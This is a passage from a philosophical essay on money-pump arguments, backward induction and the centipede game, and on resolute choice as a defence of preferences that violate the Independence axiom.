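Paying a fee f is worth $600,000 − f, so she pays whenever f is less than q × $200,000. If the fee is $100, she pays unless she is at least 99.95% sure that she would turn down a million dollars. So the exploiter only needs her to think there is a small chance that she will act on her preferences later.

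The agent cannot avoid the money pump by adopting a rule against ever paying, because *Money-Pump Arguments* already assumes she would pay some small fee to get what she prefers.

She might instead refuse to deal with exploiters in particular. If she would rather toss the coin than take an exploiter's money, she doesn't prefer the million in these circumstances, and this pump doesn't apply to her. But we can remove the exploiter. Suppose the rules of the lottery allow anyone who reaches the coin toss to claim $1 million instead. She can give up this right beforehand by filling in a form, which takes an hour. If she uses backward induction and the hour matters little enough to her, she fills in the form. She has wasted an hour, since she could have kept the right and not used it. The lost hour is a souring, as the $100 was, although nobody gains from it.

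She could also adopt a policy of turning down any offer that would complete a money pump. The policy would work if she followed it, but that would take resolute choice, because she would have to refuse the million when she would rather have it. So refusing to deal protects her only if she can keep to a plan she would rather drop, or if the prediction that she would accept the swap is unjustified for some other reason.

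## Whether one may assume rational choice after an irrational one

Refusing the buy-out is a mistake according to backward induction. If the agent with the ticket refused it, she might therefore doubt that she would choose sensibly afterwards, and so doubt that she would accept the swap. Game theorists have argued about this kind of doubt since the 1980s, mostly using the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal published in 1981.

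### The centipede game

Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann. On each turn, the player can stop the game or pass. The game lasts at most four turns, and each player cares only about their own payoff:

| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, at turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann, at turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob, at turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody | 5 | 3 |

At turn 4, Bob would stop to get 4 rather than 3. At turn 3, Ann would therefore stop and get 3, since passing would get her 2. At turn 2, Bob would stop and get 2 rather than 1. So Ann stops at turn 1 and gets 1, although both players would do better if the game reached turn 3.

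People rarely play like this. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that experimenters have repeatedly found that most people pass at their first opportunity when the total prize grows, and that they stop later in longer games. These results don't refute backward induction, because participants may have good reason to doubt each other's rationality. The objection to backward induction is that even ideally rational players might have such doubts.

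Suppose Ann passes at turn 1. Bob has now seen her do something that she would never do if she reasoned backward and trusted him to do the same. As lecture slides by Pacuit and Roy point out about a similar game, either Ann has made a mistake or she isn't confident that Bob is rational and trusts her to be. If she has made one mistake, she may make another. Let r be the probability, in Bob's view, that she would also pass at turn 3. Since he would stop at turn 4, passing now is worth

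(1 − r) × 1 + r × 4 = 1 + 3r

Stopping is worth 2, so he should pass if r is more than one third. Ann can work this out in advance. After passing at turn 1, she gets 0 if Bob stops and can get at least 3 if he passes. So she should pass if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that her move would lead him to pass, and in that case passing is not a mistake.

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, claiming that once someone has departed from the path it prescribes, rational players would not necessarily go on following it. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a similar complaint in 1989. Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, divides the standard objection into two parts. Backward induction seems to require players to expect that everyone would choose rationally at every node, and that everyone would remain confident of this even at nodes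 that only irrational play could reach. Both expectations are doubtful, because a long stretch of irrational play might weaken a player's own disposition to choose rationally and destroy the other players' confidence in that player.

### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's answer

The best-known defence is a theorem in Aumann's (1995) *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. If the players have common knowledge of their rationality, the game ends as backward induction prescribes. Common knowledge means that they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on. The theorem requires this knowledge only at the start of the game, so the knowledge need not persist after a surprising move.

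But the theorem does require a demanding kind of rationality, called substantive rationality. A substantively rational player would choose rationally at each of their nodes, including those they know nobody will reach. Critics have therefore focused on what it means to say how someone would choose at such a node.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an opposing theorem. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern (2003) recalls that at a 1998 round table Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. Halpern explains that the two understood "if the player were to reach this node" differently, and that both theorems hold under suitable assumptions.

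A shorter game illustrates the difference. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. Each gets 2 if Ann stops at turn 1, 1 if Bob stops at turn 2, 0 if Ann stops at turn 3, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, both should pass at every turn.

But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at turn 1. If she passed, he would be surprised, conclude that she makes mistakes, and expect her to stop at turn 3 too. He would therefore stop at turn 2 and take 1 rather than risk getting 0. Ann knows this, so she stops at turn 1 and takes 2. Each of them chooses rationally given what they would believe at the time, but they do not get the 3 that backward induction predicts.

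Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on the players' policies for revising their beliefs after a surprise, as well as on their prior beliefs. On his reading, we judge Bob's choice at turn 2 by the beliefs he would have after seeing Ann pass. Aumann instead judges it by what Bob already believed about her plans for turn 3, which would make stopping irrational. It seems Bob can be rational without treating Ann's move as a single slip.

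The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* reports that other authors found common knowledge of rationality problematic or even inconsistent in such games. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that within Aumann's framework each player has to know that the players are rational at later nodes, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. A critic like Stalnaker would ask why someone who had just seen a mistake should still be sure of rationality at later nodes. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), by one of the critics, accepts Aumann's claim only if we reinterpret "knowledge".

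Aumann's theorem shows that backward induction follows if the players keep their expectations about later moves after an unexpected move. It therefore does not answer the complaint, which is that rational players need not keep those expectations.

### One predicted mistake stops the persistent dean

A money pump involves only one chooser, so Bob's doubts about Ann become the chooser's doubts about herself. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that if she reached a node she could reach only by choosing irrationally, she would have reason to distrust her own rationality. They add that her irrational choices might corrupt her by becoming a bad habit.

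These doubts undermine the pump in which the dean repeats his offer whenever she refuses it. He leads her from contract A to C, then to B and back to A, with three offers at $20 each, provided she is sure she would choose rationally at every node.

*Money-Pump Arguments* shows that she can escape if she predicts some irrational choices. With these fees, one is enough. Suppose she predicts that if she accepted the first offer and refused the second, she would also refuse the third, even though she would prefer B less $40 to C less $20. Then she reasons as follows:

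1. If she had accepted the first offer, accepting the second would lead to A less $60, because she would accept the third as well. Refusing it would lead to C less $20, which she prefers, so she would refuse.
2. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to C less $20. Refusing it would lead to B less $40, because she would accept the other two. She prefers B less $40, so she refuses the first offer.

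She ends up with B less $40. She prefers the contract she paid for to C less $20, and she could not have got it for free, so the dean has not money-pumped her.

Her prediction is consistent with her being rational now. Given the prediction, accepting the first offer would be irrational, and she would make the predicted mistake only after accepting it. We could rule out the prediction by assuming that she would choose rationally even after a mistake, but the complaint is that we have no right to assume this. The mistake doesn't have to be likely, because rationality does not require her to pay the dean if it permits her to expect the mistake.

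*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to answer Pettit and Sugden with a weaker assumption. In a game where two agents can cooperate or defect in each round, the agents need not believe that they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they do not believe that they will be irrational. This may help if the agent is merely unsure what she would do, but it does not help here, because she believes that she would make a mistake.

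### When every prescribed move is the last

Rabinowicz (1998) defends backward induction only for trees in which the problem does not arise. He calls a tree BI-terminating if every move that backward induction prescribes ends the agent's choices (or, in a game, everyone's choices). The centipede game is BI-terminating, because backward induction prescribes stopping on every turn. The shorter game is not, because backward induction prescribes passing. The dean's original series of offers and the one with repeated offers aren't BI-terminating either, because in both, backward induction prescribes accepting the first offer, and another follows.

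Restricted backward induction is enough in a BI-terminating tree. It assumes only that, at nodes the agent can reach without an earlier irrational choice, she chooses rationally and trusts herself to choose rationally at other such nodes. It assumes nothing about what she would do or believe after an irrational choice.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives a similar argument for two players. He assumes that they start with common knowledge that each will choose rationally at the turns the game actually reaches. He considers the last turn that the game could reach on this assumption. Suppose it is turn 3. Then Ann must stop there, and Bob knows it. At turn 2, Bob therefore knows that he would get 1 by passing and 2 by stopping. So he stops, and the game never reaches turn 3. The same reasoning excludes turns 4 and 2, which leaves turn 1.

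This proof shows that if a later turn were the last that the game could reach, the player moving just before it would already have stopped. Unlike ordinary backward induction, it does not depend on what the players would do after a surprising move. Aumann remarks that common knowledge of this weaker kind of rationality is not enough in every game. Even in the centipede game, the players must be certain of each other's rationality. That certainty matters because a one-in-three doubt could change what Bob should do, as his calculation with r shows.

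### The upfront pump

Using restricted backward induction against cyclic preferences requires a BI-terminating tree. Rabinowicz (2001) found one in which the agent misses out on a benefit, in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. She again prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A, and the dean offers to swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a small bonus. The offers end as soon as she refuses one.

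At the last offer, she would keep C, because she prefers it even to A with the bonus. She would therefore keep B at the second, so she keeps A at the first. If she had accepted every offer, she would have had the same contract plus the bonus. But she hasn't paid anyone, and Rabinowicz thought at the time that the dean could exploit her only with a tree that is not BI-terminating.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed in 2020 that this was wrong. In their upfront pump, the dean asks for money at the start, and the offers end as soon as she accepts one:

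| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She keeps A and pays $20 | She gets the second offer |
| Second | She swaps A for B | She gets the third offer |
| Third | She swaps A for C | She keeps A and pays nothing |

At the third offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At the second, she would take B, because she prefers it to C. So the first offer is in effect a choice between A less $20 and B. She prefers A less $20, so she pays. Taken by itself, the first offer is absurd, because her $20 buys only an end to the offers.

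This uses ordinary backward induction, which assumes that she would choose rationally even after wrongly refusing the first offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can reach the same result without that assumption, by supposing that a refusal is rational and deriving a contradiction:

1. Suppose it is rational for her to refuse the first offer. She can then reach the second offer without making a mistake, so she would choose rationally there and still trust herself.
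2. Suppose it is also rational for her to refuse the second offer. She can then reach the third without making a mistake, so she would take C there, and at the second offer she would foresee this.
3. At the second offer, refusing would therefore lead to C and accepting would give her B. She prefers B, so refusing would be irrational, which contradicts step 2.
4. So if it is rational to refuse the first offer, she would accept the second and end up with B. She foresees this when she considers the first offer.
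5. But she prefers A less $20 to B, so it is irrational to refuse the first offer, which contradicts step 1.

The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and refusing the first offer is irrational. The proof includes no claim about what she would do after an irrational refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz adapted the proof from John Broome and Rabinowicz's argument about the centipede game.

The proof does not show that paying is rational, because she might have no rational option. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that paying is clearly rational if she expects that she would otherwise accept the second offer, and she may well expect that. Insisting that she has no rational option would also do little to defend cyclic preferences, because preferences that leave someone without a rational choice seem no better than preferences that make her pay.

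A predicted mistake protected her from the persistent dean, but it does not protect her here. Suppose she predicts that she would irrationally refuse the second and third offers and so keep A for free. If that prediction were justified, she could rationally refuse the first offer. But she would then reach the later offers without having made a mistake, so under the restricted assumption she would choose rationally there and trusts herself to do so. She therefore can't also expect to refuse them. With the persistent dean, the prediction made it irrational to enter the branch where the mistake would occur, so the restricted assumption did not apply there.

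Gustafsson and Rabinowicz try the same proof on the persistent dean. If it is rational to refuse the first offer, she accepts the other two and ends up with B less $40. To derive a contradiction, we would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A less $60, which she prefers. But if it is irrational to accept the first offer, we can't assume that she would choose rationally afterwards. She might end up with C less $20, which she likes less than B less $40, and then it would be rational to refuse the first offer after all.

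The upfront pump also works on longer cycles. The dean first asks for money to let her keep A, and then offers the other contracts in order of preference, starting with the one just below A in the cycle. He can even ask for a million dollars if, however much two neighbouring contracts cost, she still prefers the one she likes better when it costs one cent more than the other. He first offers to let her keep A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000, and so on, down to C for one cent. If she refused every offer, she would keep A for free. The same proof shows that she accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars.

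Even the restricted assumption is harder to accept in this case, because it would have to cover chains of up to a hundred million refusals. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't need such a large loss, and the three-offer version requires only two predictions.

### The same proof for Independence

The pump with the ticket is even shorter. The agent can pay $100 to end the offers, or refuse and, if the event E occurs, get the chance to swap her coin toss for $1 million, which she prefers. The proof needs only one supposition:

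1. Suppose it is rational for her to refuse to pay the $100.
2. If E then occurs, she faces the swap without having made a mistake. (Whether E occurs is a matter of chance, so it is no evidence about her rationality.) She would therefore choose rationally and take the million.
3. She foresees this at the start, so for her, refusing to pay amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
4. She prefers the ticket less $100, so it is irrational to refuse to pay. This contradicts step 1.

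The agent has to predict only one of her own choices, which is between $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. No choices come after the swap, so when she faces it, it would not matter if she had stopped trusting her future self. To escape the pump without a plan, she would have to predict that refusing to pay $100 would make her irrational enough to turn down the $1 million she wanted.

She would also have to be almost certain of this (at least 99.95% sure, with the numbers used earlier). In the centipede game, a one-in-three chance that Ann would make another mistake could give Bob enough reason to pass. The ticket-holder's ordinary doubts about herself would make no difference, because the exploiter can make his fee tiny compared with what she stands to lose.

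Someone with the Allais preferences faces a pump with two possible later choices, one if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. She will face at most one of them, and it will be her last choice. If it were rational for her to refuse the first offer, she could reach either choice without a mistake and would accept the swap there. The proof therefore works for her too.

It also covers violations of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA) in the tree where an option disappears. Suppose it is rational for the farmer to refuse z without paying to keep x. After the dealer withdrew z, she would then face the choice between x and y without having made a mistake, and would take y. But x less the fee has a smaller worst regret than y, so refusing is irrational, contrary to the supposition. As before, this assumes that she measures regret only against the outcomes she expects to be able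 to get.

### Preferences with gaps

Gustafsson's arguments for the stronger versions of Independence also rely on Completeness and Transitivity. His argument for Transitivity turns violations of it into cyclic preferences and then uses the upfront pump, so restricted backward induction is enough for that step. The pump for Completeness is less straightforward.

Take someone with a preferential gap between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo, which a few hundred dollars would not close. She has the Rome job, and an exploiter will make her up to four offers, which end as soon as she accepts one:

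1. She can pay $100 to keep the Rome job.
2. She can pay $200 to keep the Rome job.
3. She can swap to the Oslo job for free.
4. She can swap to the Oslo job for $100.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either job. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with Oslo less $100 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Oslo for free, so she accepts the third. At the second offer, she might pay $200 for Rome or go on to Oslo. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with Rome less $200 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Rome less $100, so she accepts the first offer, paying $100 for a job she could have kept for free.

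This tree is not BI-terminating, because she may rationally refuse the second offer, and another offer follows. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson extends the proof by contradiction to this tree, still without assuming anything about choices after a mistake. But he also needs a principle of precaution, which forbids her to pass up an option for a course that might turn out worse and could not turn out better.

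One might object that she needs no precaution if she is certain how she would choose. Suppose she always picks the northernmost option when she has no preference. She then knows she would never pay the $200, so she seems to risk nothing by refusing the first offer. Gustafsson replies that his argument for the precaution principle does not depend on what she expects to do. He suspects that the objection seems attractive because one assumes that breaking her own rule would be irrational. That assumption would conflict with decision-tree separability, since the rule would bind her at the later node even though both options there were otherwise permissible.

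The case for the strong version of Independence therefore survives the complaint about mistakes, but at the cost of a more disputable premise.

### How much of McClennen's objection survives

If McClennen had this complaint in mind in 2009, his objection was a good one against the pump with the persistent dean. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz agree that this pump's use of backward induction is open to question. The objection also applies to Seidenfeld's 1988 argument, which needs the same strong assumption. The upfront pump did not appear until 2020, although there were earlier versions of the Independence pump.

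The same objection fails against the pump with the ticket. McClennen would still be right that the agent pays only because she reasons backward, since restricted backward induction is a form of backward induction. But he also claimed that she has no reason to regard its conclusions as relevant, and here she has one. She needs to conclude only that she would later accept $1 million in exchange for a gamble she likes less. We ordinarily predict what people will do from what they want, and she has better evidence about her own wants than an exploiter has.

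She might know from experience that she often turns down things she wants. She could then reasonably refuse to pay, and so avoid being exploited. But a money-pump argument concerns agents who are rational apart from the preferences in question, and she would avoid exploitation only because she is irrational in another way.

A defender of her preferences therefore needs a different reason to think she would turn down the million. McClennen's resolute agent has one, since she planned to refuse both offers. If she can rationally keep to that plan, turning down the million would not be a mistake, so she can refuse to pay the $100 without expecting to make one. Step 2 of the proof rules this out by assuming that her preference for the million settles what it is rational for her to do.

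## Whether a rational agent may keep to a plan she would now rather drop

The proof that the agent with the ticket must pay $100 includes the prediction that, if she refused to pay and the event E occurred, she would swap an even chance of $3 million (B) for $1 million (A). She would certainly do so if she faced that choice on its own. But by the time of the swap she has run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing (C), and she may have planned from the start to keep B. According to decision-tree separability, neither fact can affect what it is rational for her to do, because both concern parts of the tree that she can no longer reach. Restricted backward induction relies on this principle as much as the ordinary form does. It limits the nodes at which we assume she chooses rationally, but separability determines what counts as a rational choice at those nodes.

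A resolute agent refuses the buy-out because she plans to refuse the later swap, and she keeps to that plan when the swap is offered. She holds BpC throughout and pays nothing. If keeping to the plan is rational, she can expect herself to do it, and the proof fails at its second step.

### What a resolute agent gains and gives up

In the simple model from earlier, which gives any probability below 1 only 60% of its usual weight, she values the three plans at the start as follows:

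| Plan | Who follows it | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Resolute agent | $600,000 |
| Pay for the buy-out | Sophisticated agent | $599,900 |
| Refuse the buy-out, accept the swap | Naive agent | $400,000 |

The resolute agent ends up with $100 more than the sophisticated one whether or not E occurs and however the coin lands. But once E has occurred, she values the million dollars at $100,000 more than the coin toss. Unless the plan has changed how she values the two options, she gives up that much by keeping to it.

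McClennen's main argument for resolute choice is that it best satisfies the preferences the agent has at the start. That is a good reason to make the plan, but at the swap she also needs a reason to carry it out. The philosopher David Gauthier offered one, which *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses. She can compare what she gets by keeping to the plan with what she could have expected had she never adopted it. Without the plan she would have paid for the buy-out, which gave her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $100. Keeping to the plan now gives her an even chance of $3 million, so she is still better off than she could have expected to be without it.

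Drawing on Michael Bratman's work, Gustafsson objects that Gauthier makes the wrong comparison. By the time of the swap, the agent can no longer have the ticket less $100. She can either keep the coin toss or take $1 million, and she prefers the $1 million.

Gauthier could answer that she has the chance to take the million only because she planned to turn it down. If she had expected to accept it, she would have paid for the buy-out, and the exploiter would never have offered her the million. Gustafsson could agree and still deny that how she reached a choice gives her a reason to choose one option over another. Neither side here offers an argument that the other has to accept. They disagree about separability itself, that is, about whether reasons can come from a part of the tree she has left.

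### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond tried to derive the axioms of expected utility theory from how a rational agent would choose in decision trees. He relied on a principle he called consequentialism, a word other writers use for separability. If an agent cares only about the consequences of her choices, the consequences she ends up with should not depend on whether she chooses all at once or in steps. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) explains the argument using McClennen's reconstruction, which combines this principle with sophisticated choice and some technical assumptions. Only someone who maximises expected utility can satisfy all of these conditions.

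We can see how the argument supports the weak version of Independence by removing the buy-out from the tree with the ticket, so that the agent just waits to see whether E occurs and then chooses between A and B:

1. She prefers A to B, so if she is sophisticated, she will take A.
2. She therefore ends up with ApC, although she could have had BpC.
3. By consequentialism, she would also be willing to choose ApC over BpC if she had to settle the matter at the start.
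4. So she does not prefer BpC to ApC.

The same reasoning applies to the Allais gambles. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets and first announces only whether the number is above 89. If it is, the agent chooses between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it is 89 or lower, she gets $1 million in one version of the game and nothing in the other. When she chooses, the rest of the tree is the same in both versions. If she treats the two choices alike, she ends up with either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4, never the Allais combination of 1 and 4.

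Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected separability, the assumption that an agent must value her remaining options as if nothing else had been possible. In a passage that *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes, he writes that for an agent who violates Independence, a risk she has run without suffering the bad result is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant. On his view, requiring her to ignore that risk begs the question. She rejects Independence because she thinks that the value of an option can depend on what else might have happened.

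Machina's reply protects the agent with the ticket. When she could swap, she would still value B as part of BpC and A as part of ApC. She prefers BpC, so she would keep the coin toss. Because she can predict this, she has no reason to pay the $100.

But Machina's reply does not fit the reasons that made her preferences seem sensible. She was willing to gamble on the larger prize only when she might get nothing either way. Once E has occurred, she can avoid that risk entirely, so her own reasons favour the million. Machina's reply suits a slightly different person, who treats the ticket as a single gamble. That person accepted at the start that she might go home with nothing, and she doesn't mind whether that happens before the coin toss or because of it.

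It is also unclear which past risks should count. Suppose the only earlier risk was a one-in-a-million chance that the organisers would cancel the lottery and leave her with nothing. In the simple model, this would make her refuse the million, because anything short of certainty loses 40% of its weight. In a smoother model it would take a larger risk, but everyone who faces a choice has already survived many risks, so a follower of Machina has to say where the decision tree begins. He could reply that any theory has to specify which risks belong to the same decision, but someone who accepts separability doesn't need to settle that at the swap.

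The word "consumed" suggests an analogy with food. Someone who has just eaten a large lunch may reasonably want a smaller dinner, because the lunch affects how hungry she is now. A risk that came to nothing may have no such effect, unless it leaves her feeling relieved or more daring. If it does, we could include that feeling in our description of the outcomes, and separability would allow her to take it into account.

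The charge that the pump begs the question is only partly right. Elga and Gustafsson defend their related assumption about learning with a lottery in which someone draws a number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number is either 5 or 18, you need to compare two lottery tickets only by what they pay for those two numbers. Buchak, for example, rejects Independence, but her theory of risk is compatible with this assumption, so the pump does not beg the question against everyone who rejects Independence. But it uses a premise that Machina rejects for much the same reason that he rejects Independence.

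### Choosing against one's preference

A plan could lead her to refuse the million in several ways. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. Applied to the swap, they are:

| Approach | What she does at the swap |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She prefers the million but follows the plan anyway |
| Revision | She refuses because adopting the plan has made her prefer the coin toss |
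| Constraint | She refuses because adopting the plan has made her unable to accept |
| Second-order | She prefers the million but also has a preference for being steadfast, and acts on that |
| Fine-grained | She prefers "the coin toss, having kept to my plan" to "the million, having abandoned it" |
| Conservative | She accepts the million, because she follows a plan only if she does not prefer to abandon it |

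Gustafsson attributes the counter-preferential approach to Gauthier and to Buchak, whose theory permits the Allais preferences and who therefore needs an answer to the money pumps. He objects that a preference between prospects is supposed to take account of everything the agent cares about, including risk and any value she places on keeping to plans. If she still prefers the million with all of that taken into account, turning it down is irrational.

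Whether she can choose against her preference depends on what preferences are. If they merely represent what she is disposed to choose, as many economists think, an agent who reliably keeps the coin toss doesn't prefer the million. If they are judgements about which option is more desirable, she can choose against them, but doing so looks like weakness of will.

The best defence of choosing this way is in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, so we need to know which of her attitudes determine her ends. The paper considers three answers:

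- Her ends depend on her preferences between the prospects still open to her. She should then take the million at the swap, but she does nothing wrong by ending up with a prospect that she liked less at the start.
- Her ends depend on her preferences between the prospects open to her at the start. She should then keep the coin toss, so separability is false.
- Her ends depend only on how she values outcomes, which in her case means money. Prospects are merely means to outcomes.

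Hammond's argument relies on the first answer to justify sophisticated choice and on the second to justify consequentialism. Neither answer justifies both, so the paper concludes that Hammond has not shown the agent to be irrational.

Gustafsson's pump is harder to dismiss, because the agent who pays $100 does worse in every possible case. But even then, paying need not be irrational if we treat her attitudes to prospects as ends in themselves. She might care so much about knowing in advance what she will get that she prefers a safe prospect to one that would turn out better whatever happened. The paper therefore argues that we can criticise her for paying only if we accept the third answer.

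The third answer also gives her a way to avoid paying. Suppose the Cookie Monster wants nothing but cookies and can give up 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Either accepting or refusing seems a reasonable way to pursue his end, though giving up 99 would not be. Similarly, $1 million and an even chance of $3 million are both reasonable choices for someone who wants money. So she may refuse to pay the $100 and then keep the coin toss, even though she would rather have the million. Or she may refuse to pay, even though she would rather pay, and then take the million. In both cases she goes against one of her preferences, but she does not follow a plan that leaves her worse off whatever happens.

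The paper does not extend this to someone whose preferences between outcomes change under temptation, as Ulysses's do when he hears the Sirens. Unlike the ticket-holder, who wants more money throughout, Ulysses would be acting against his ends at that moment if he kept sailing while most wanting to stay.

This is a serious answer to Gustafsson, but it has a gap. Even if she could reasonably have preferred the coin toss, it does not follow that she can reasonably choose it when she in fact prefers the million. Someone may think that rationality requires our choices to fit our preferences, whatever they are. The paper's reply would be that such a requirement does nothing to help her get what she wants, and here costs her $100. Gustafsson would reply that her preferences, not the requirement, cost her the $100. Each reply again relies on its side's starting view, in this case about whether a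 preference between lotteries has authority of its own.

### Revising one's preferences

McClennen himself thinks that a plan affects what the agent values. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an abstract money pump of three offers. In terms of the dean's contracts, suppose someone plans to accept two swaps and stop at B less $40, although she prefers A less $60. On McClennen's account, her commitment has reversed this preference by the time of the last offer, so she no longer wants to swap. Likewise, the ticket-holder would come to prefer the coin toss to the million, so she would not have to act against her preference.

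Gustafsson has three objections to this approach. The most important is that the agent escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences it was aimed at. Once she has revised them, she prefers B to A and BpC to ApC, as Independence requires. He is therefore not troubled by evidence that real people don't let others pump them for money repeatedly. If they avoid it by changing their preferences, they have made the change the argument supports.

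McClennen could answer that the change is temporary and applies only to this ticket. If someone offers her the same choice next week without a lottery beforehand, she will again take the million. So she has a reason to adapt her preferences to her plans, but not to have an expected utility maximiser's preferences all the time. I find this answer fairly persuasive against the claim that she has abandoned her original preferences. But in giving it, McClennen would concede that she can't safely keep them throughout the series of offers.

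Gustafsson next objects that the original tree omits one of the agent's options, which is to revise her preferences. She could refuse the buy-out with or without changing them, and a tree should show all her choices. Rabinowicz rejects a general version of this objection. It would be right, he argues, if choosing a plan and following it were a single act, but a resolute agent "is not a robot" and can still depart from the plan at each step. Since she makes the same series of choices as before, the tree has not changed.

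This reply works if the plan merely influences her later decision. But if she makes the plan to change her preferences, Gustafsson seems right that making it is an extra act with its own effects. People do not usually draw separate branches in a decision tree for accepting an offer after careful thought and accepting it without any, but they would draw a separate branch for taking a pill that changes what they want. It is hard to say which case a resolution resembles more.

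His remaining objection is that we could add the extra option to the tree and put a price on it. Suppose it takes her an unpleasant evening to stop wanting the million, and she would pay $500 to avoid that. The buy-out costs only $100, so she pays the exploiter, even though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers. McClennen would deny that she could, because she could not bring herself to refuse both without the unpleasant evening. The disagreement is thus about whether a plan is available to her when she would not carry it out. Defenders of the pump say that it is, since only her own preferences prevent her from carrying it out. McClennen can reply that if the plan is available, she may as well follow it.

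The constraint approach faces the same two objections about the tree, and a further problem. On this approach, the agent refuses the million because her plan has made her unable to accept it. But people who make a plan normally remain able to change their minds, even if they don't. If Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast, he cannot steer towards the Sirens, and that is a different option from sailing past them unbound. A defender of resolute choice has little reason to accept this approach, because it removes the later choice that the agent was supposed to make resolutely.

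### Describing the outcomes more finely

On the second-order approach, her ordinary preferences still favour the million, but she also has a preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that her overall preferences should already include that preference. If she cares more about being steadfast than about the difference between the million and the coin toss, she prefers, all things considered, to keep the coin toss. The natural response is to describe her options in more detail. Gustafsson attributes this fine-grained approach to Machina and to McClennen's 2009 chapter.

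Machina has an example in which the more detailed description seems right. A mother has one treat that she cannot divide. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter Abigail and giving it to her son Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. These preferences violate the biconditional version of Independence. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins. If the mother ignored the toss, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. Instead, she gives Abigail the treat, and the toss seems to be her reason.

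Gustafsson agrees that she is rational, but he thinks the example leaves separability intact. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat unfairly". With the outcomes described this way, she can decide by looking only at what is still possible, and her preferences no longer violate Independence.

Gustafsson thinks the ticket-holder can't use the same defence. She would have to distinguish her options at the swap as "the coin toss, having kept to my plan" and "the million, having abandoned it". He allows such distinctions only where an agent can rationally care about them, and he thinks she can't rationally care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. Her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having once decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it.

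He supports this with a point about the upfront pump against cyclic preferences. An agent who plans to refuse every offer and keep contract A already prefers C to A when she makes the plan, so apart from the plan itself, she has always wanted to take C at the last offer. The agent with the ticket, by contrast, prefers BpC to ApC at the start, so she would rather refuse the swap than accept it. Her plan therefore matches a preference she had before she made it. This makes resolute choice easier to defend for someone who violates Independence than for someone with cyclic preferences, although Gustafsson can still say that the agent's earlier preference does not matter now.

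She might instead care about not being money-pumped. She might then refuse the third swap in the dean's original series of offers, because accepting it would mean paying for something she could have had for free. Gustafsson replies that the free contract is by then a sunk cost, since she can no longer have it whatever she does.

That reply does not apply directly to the ticket, because she considers the buy-out before she has lost anything. But Gustafsson points out that once she has refused the buy-out, the exploiter can no longer pump her. Her dislike of being pumped would not stop her from taking the million, so refusing the buy-out would still lead to ApC. In the simple model, she would give up $199,900 in value to avoid paying an exploiter $100. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care so much about being pumped, since she knows she won't keep the ticket for free.

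This answer is awkward for Gustafsson's own argument. If the agent should treat the free ticket as already lost, it is less obvious why paying $100 shows that anything is wrong with her. Levi could say that she has made the best of her situation. Gustafsson replies that the free ticket is out of reach only because of her preferences, which are what he criticises. But someone who doubts that those preferences are irrational will want a reason other than the loss, since Gustafsson has just told the agent not to mind the loss for its own sake.

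The fine-grained approach creates problems for opponents of Independence too. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* notes that we could include in each outcome the whole gamble that it came from. Expected utility theorists sometimes do this to defend their theory from apparent counterexamples such as the Allais preferences. But then almost any pattern of preferences satisfies the axioms, so they give little guidance about how to choose. It also becomes unclear which trees are possible, since an outcome whose description includes one tree cannot appear in another. And the approach doesn't help an agent who cares only about money, though she too can have the Allais preferences.

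The conservative approach doesn't help the agent with the ticket, but it could block the argument for Completeness that the stronger versions of Independence rely on. The person with the gap between jobs in Rome and Oslo plans to refuse all four offers and keep the Rome job. At the last offer, she has no preference between Rome and Oslo minus $100. If rationality requires her to follow her plan in such cases, she will keep the Rome job, so she doesn't need to pay at the first offer as a precaution.

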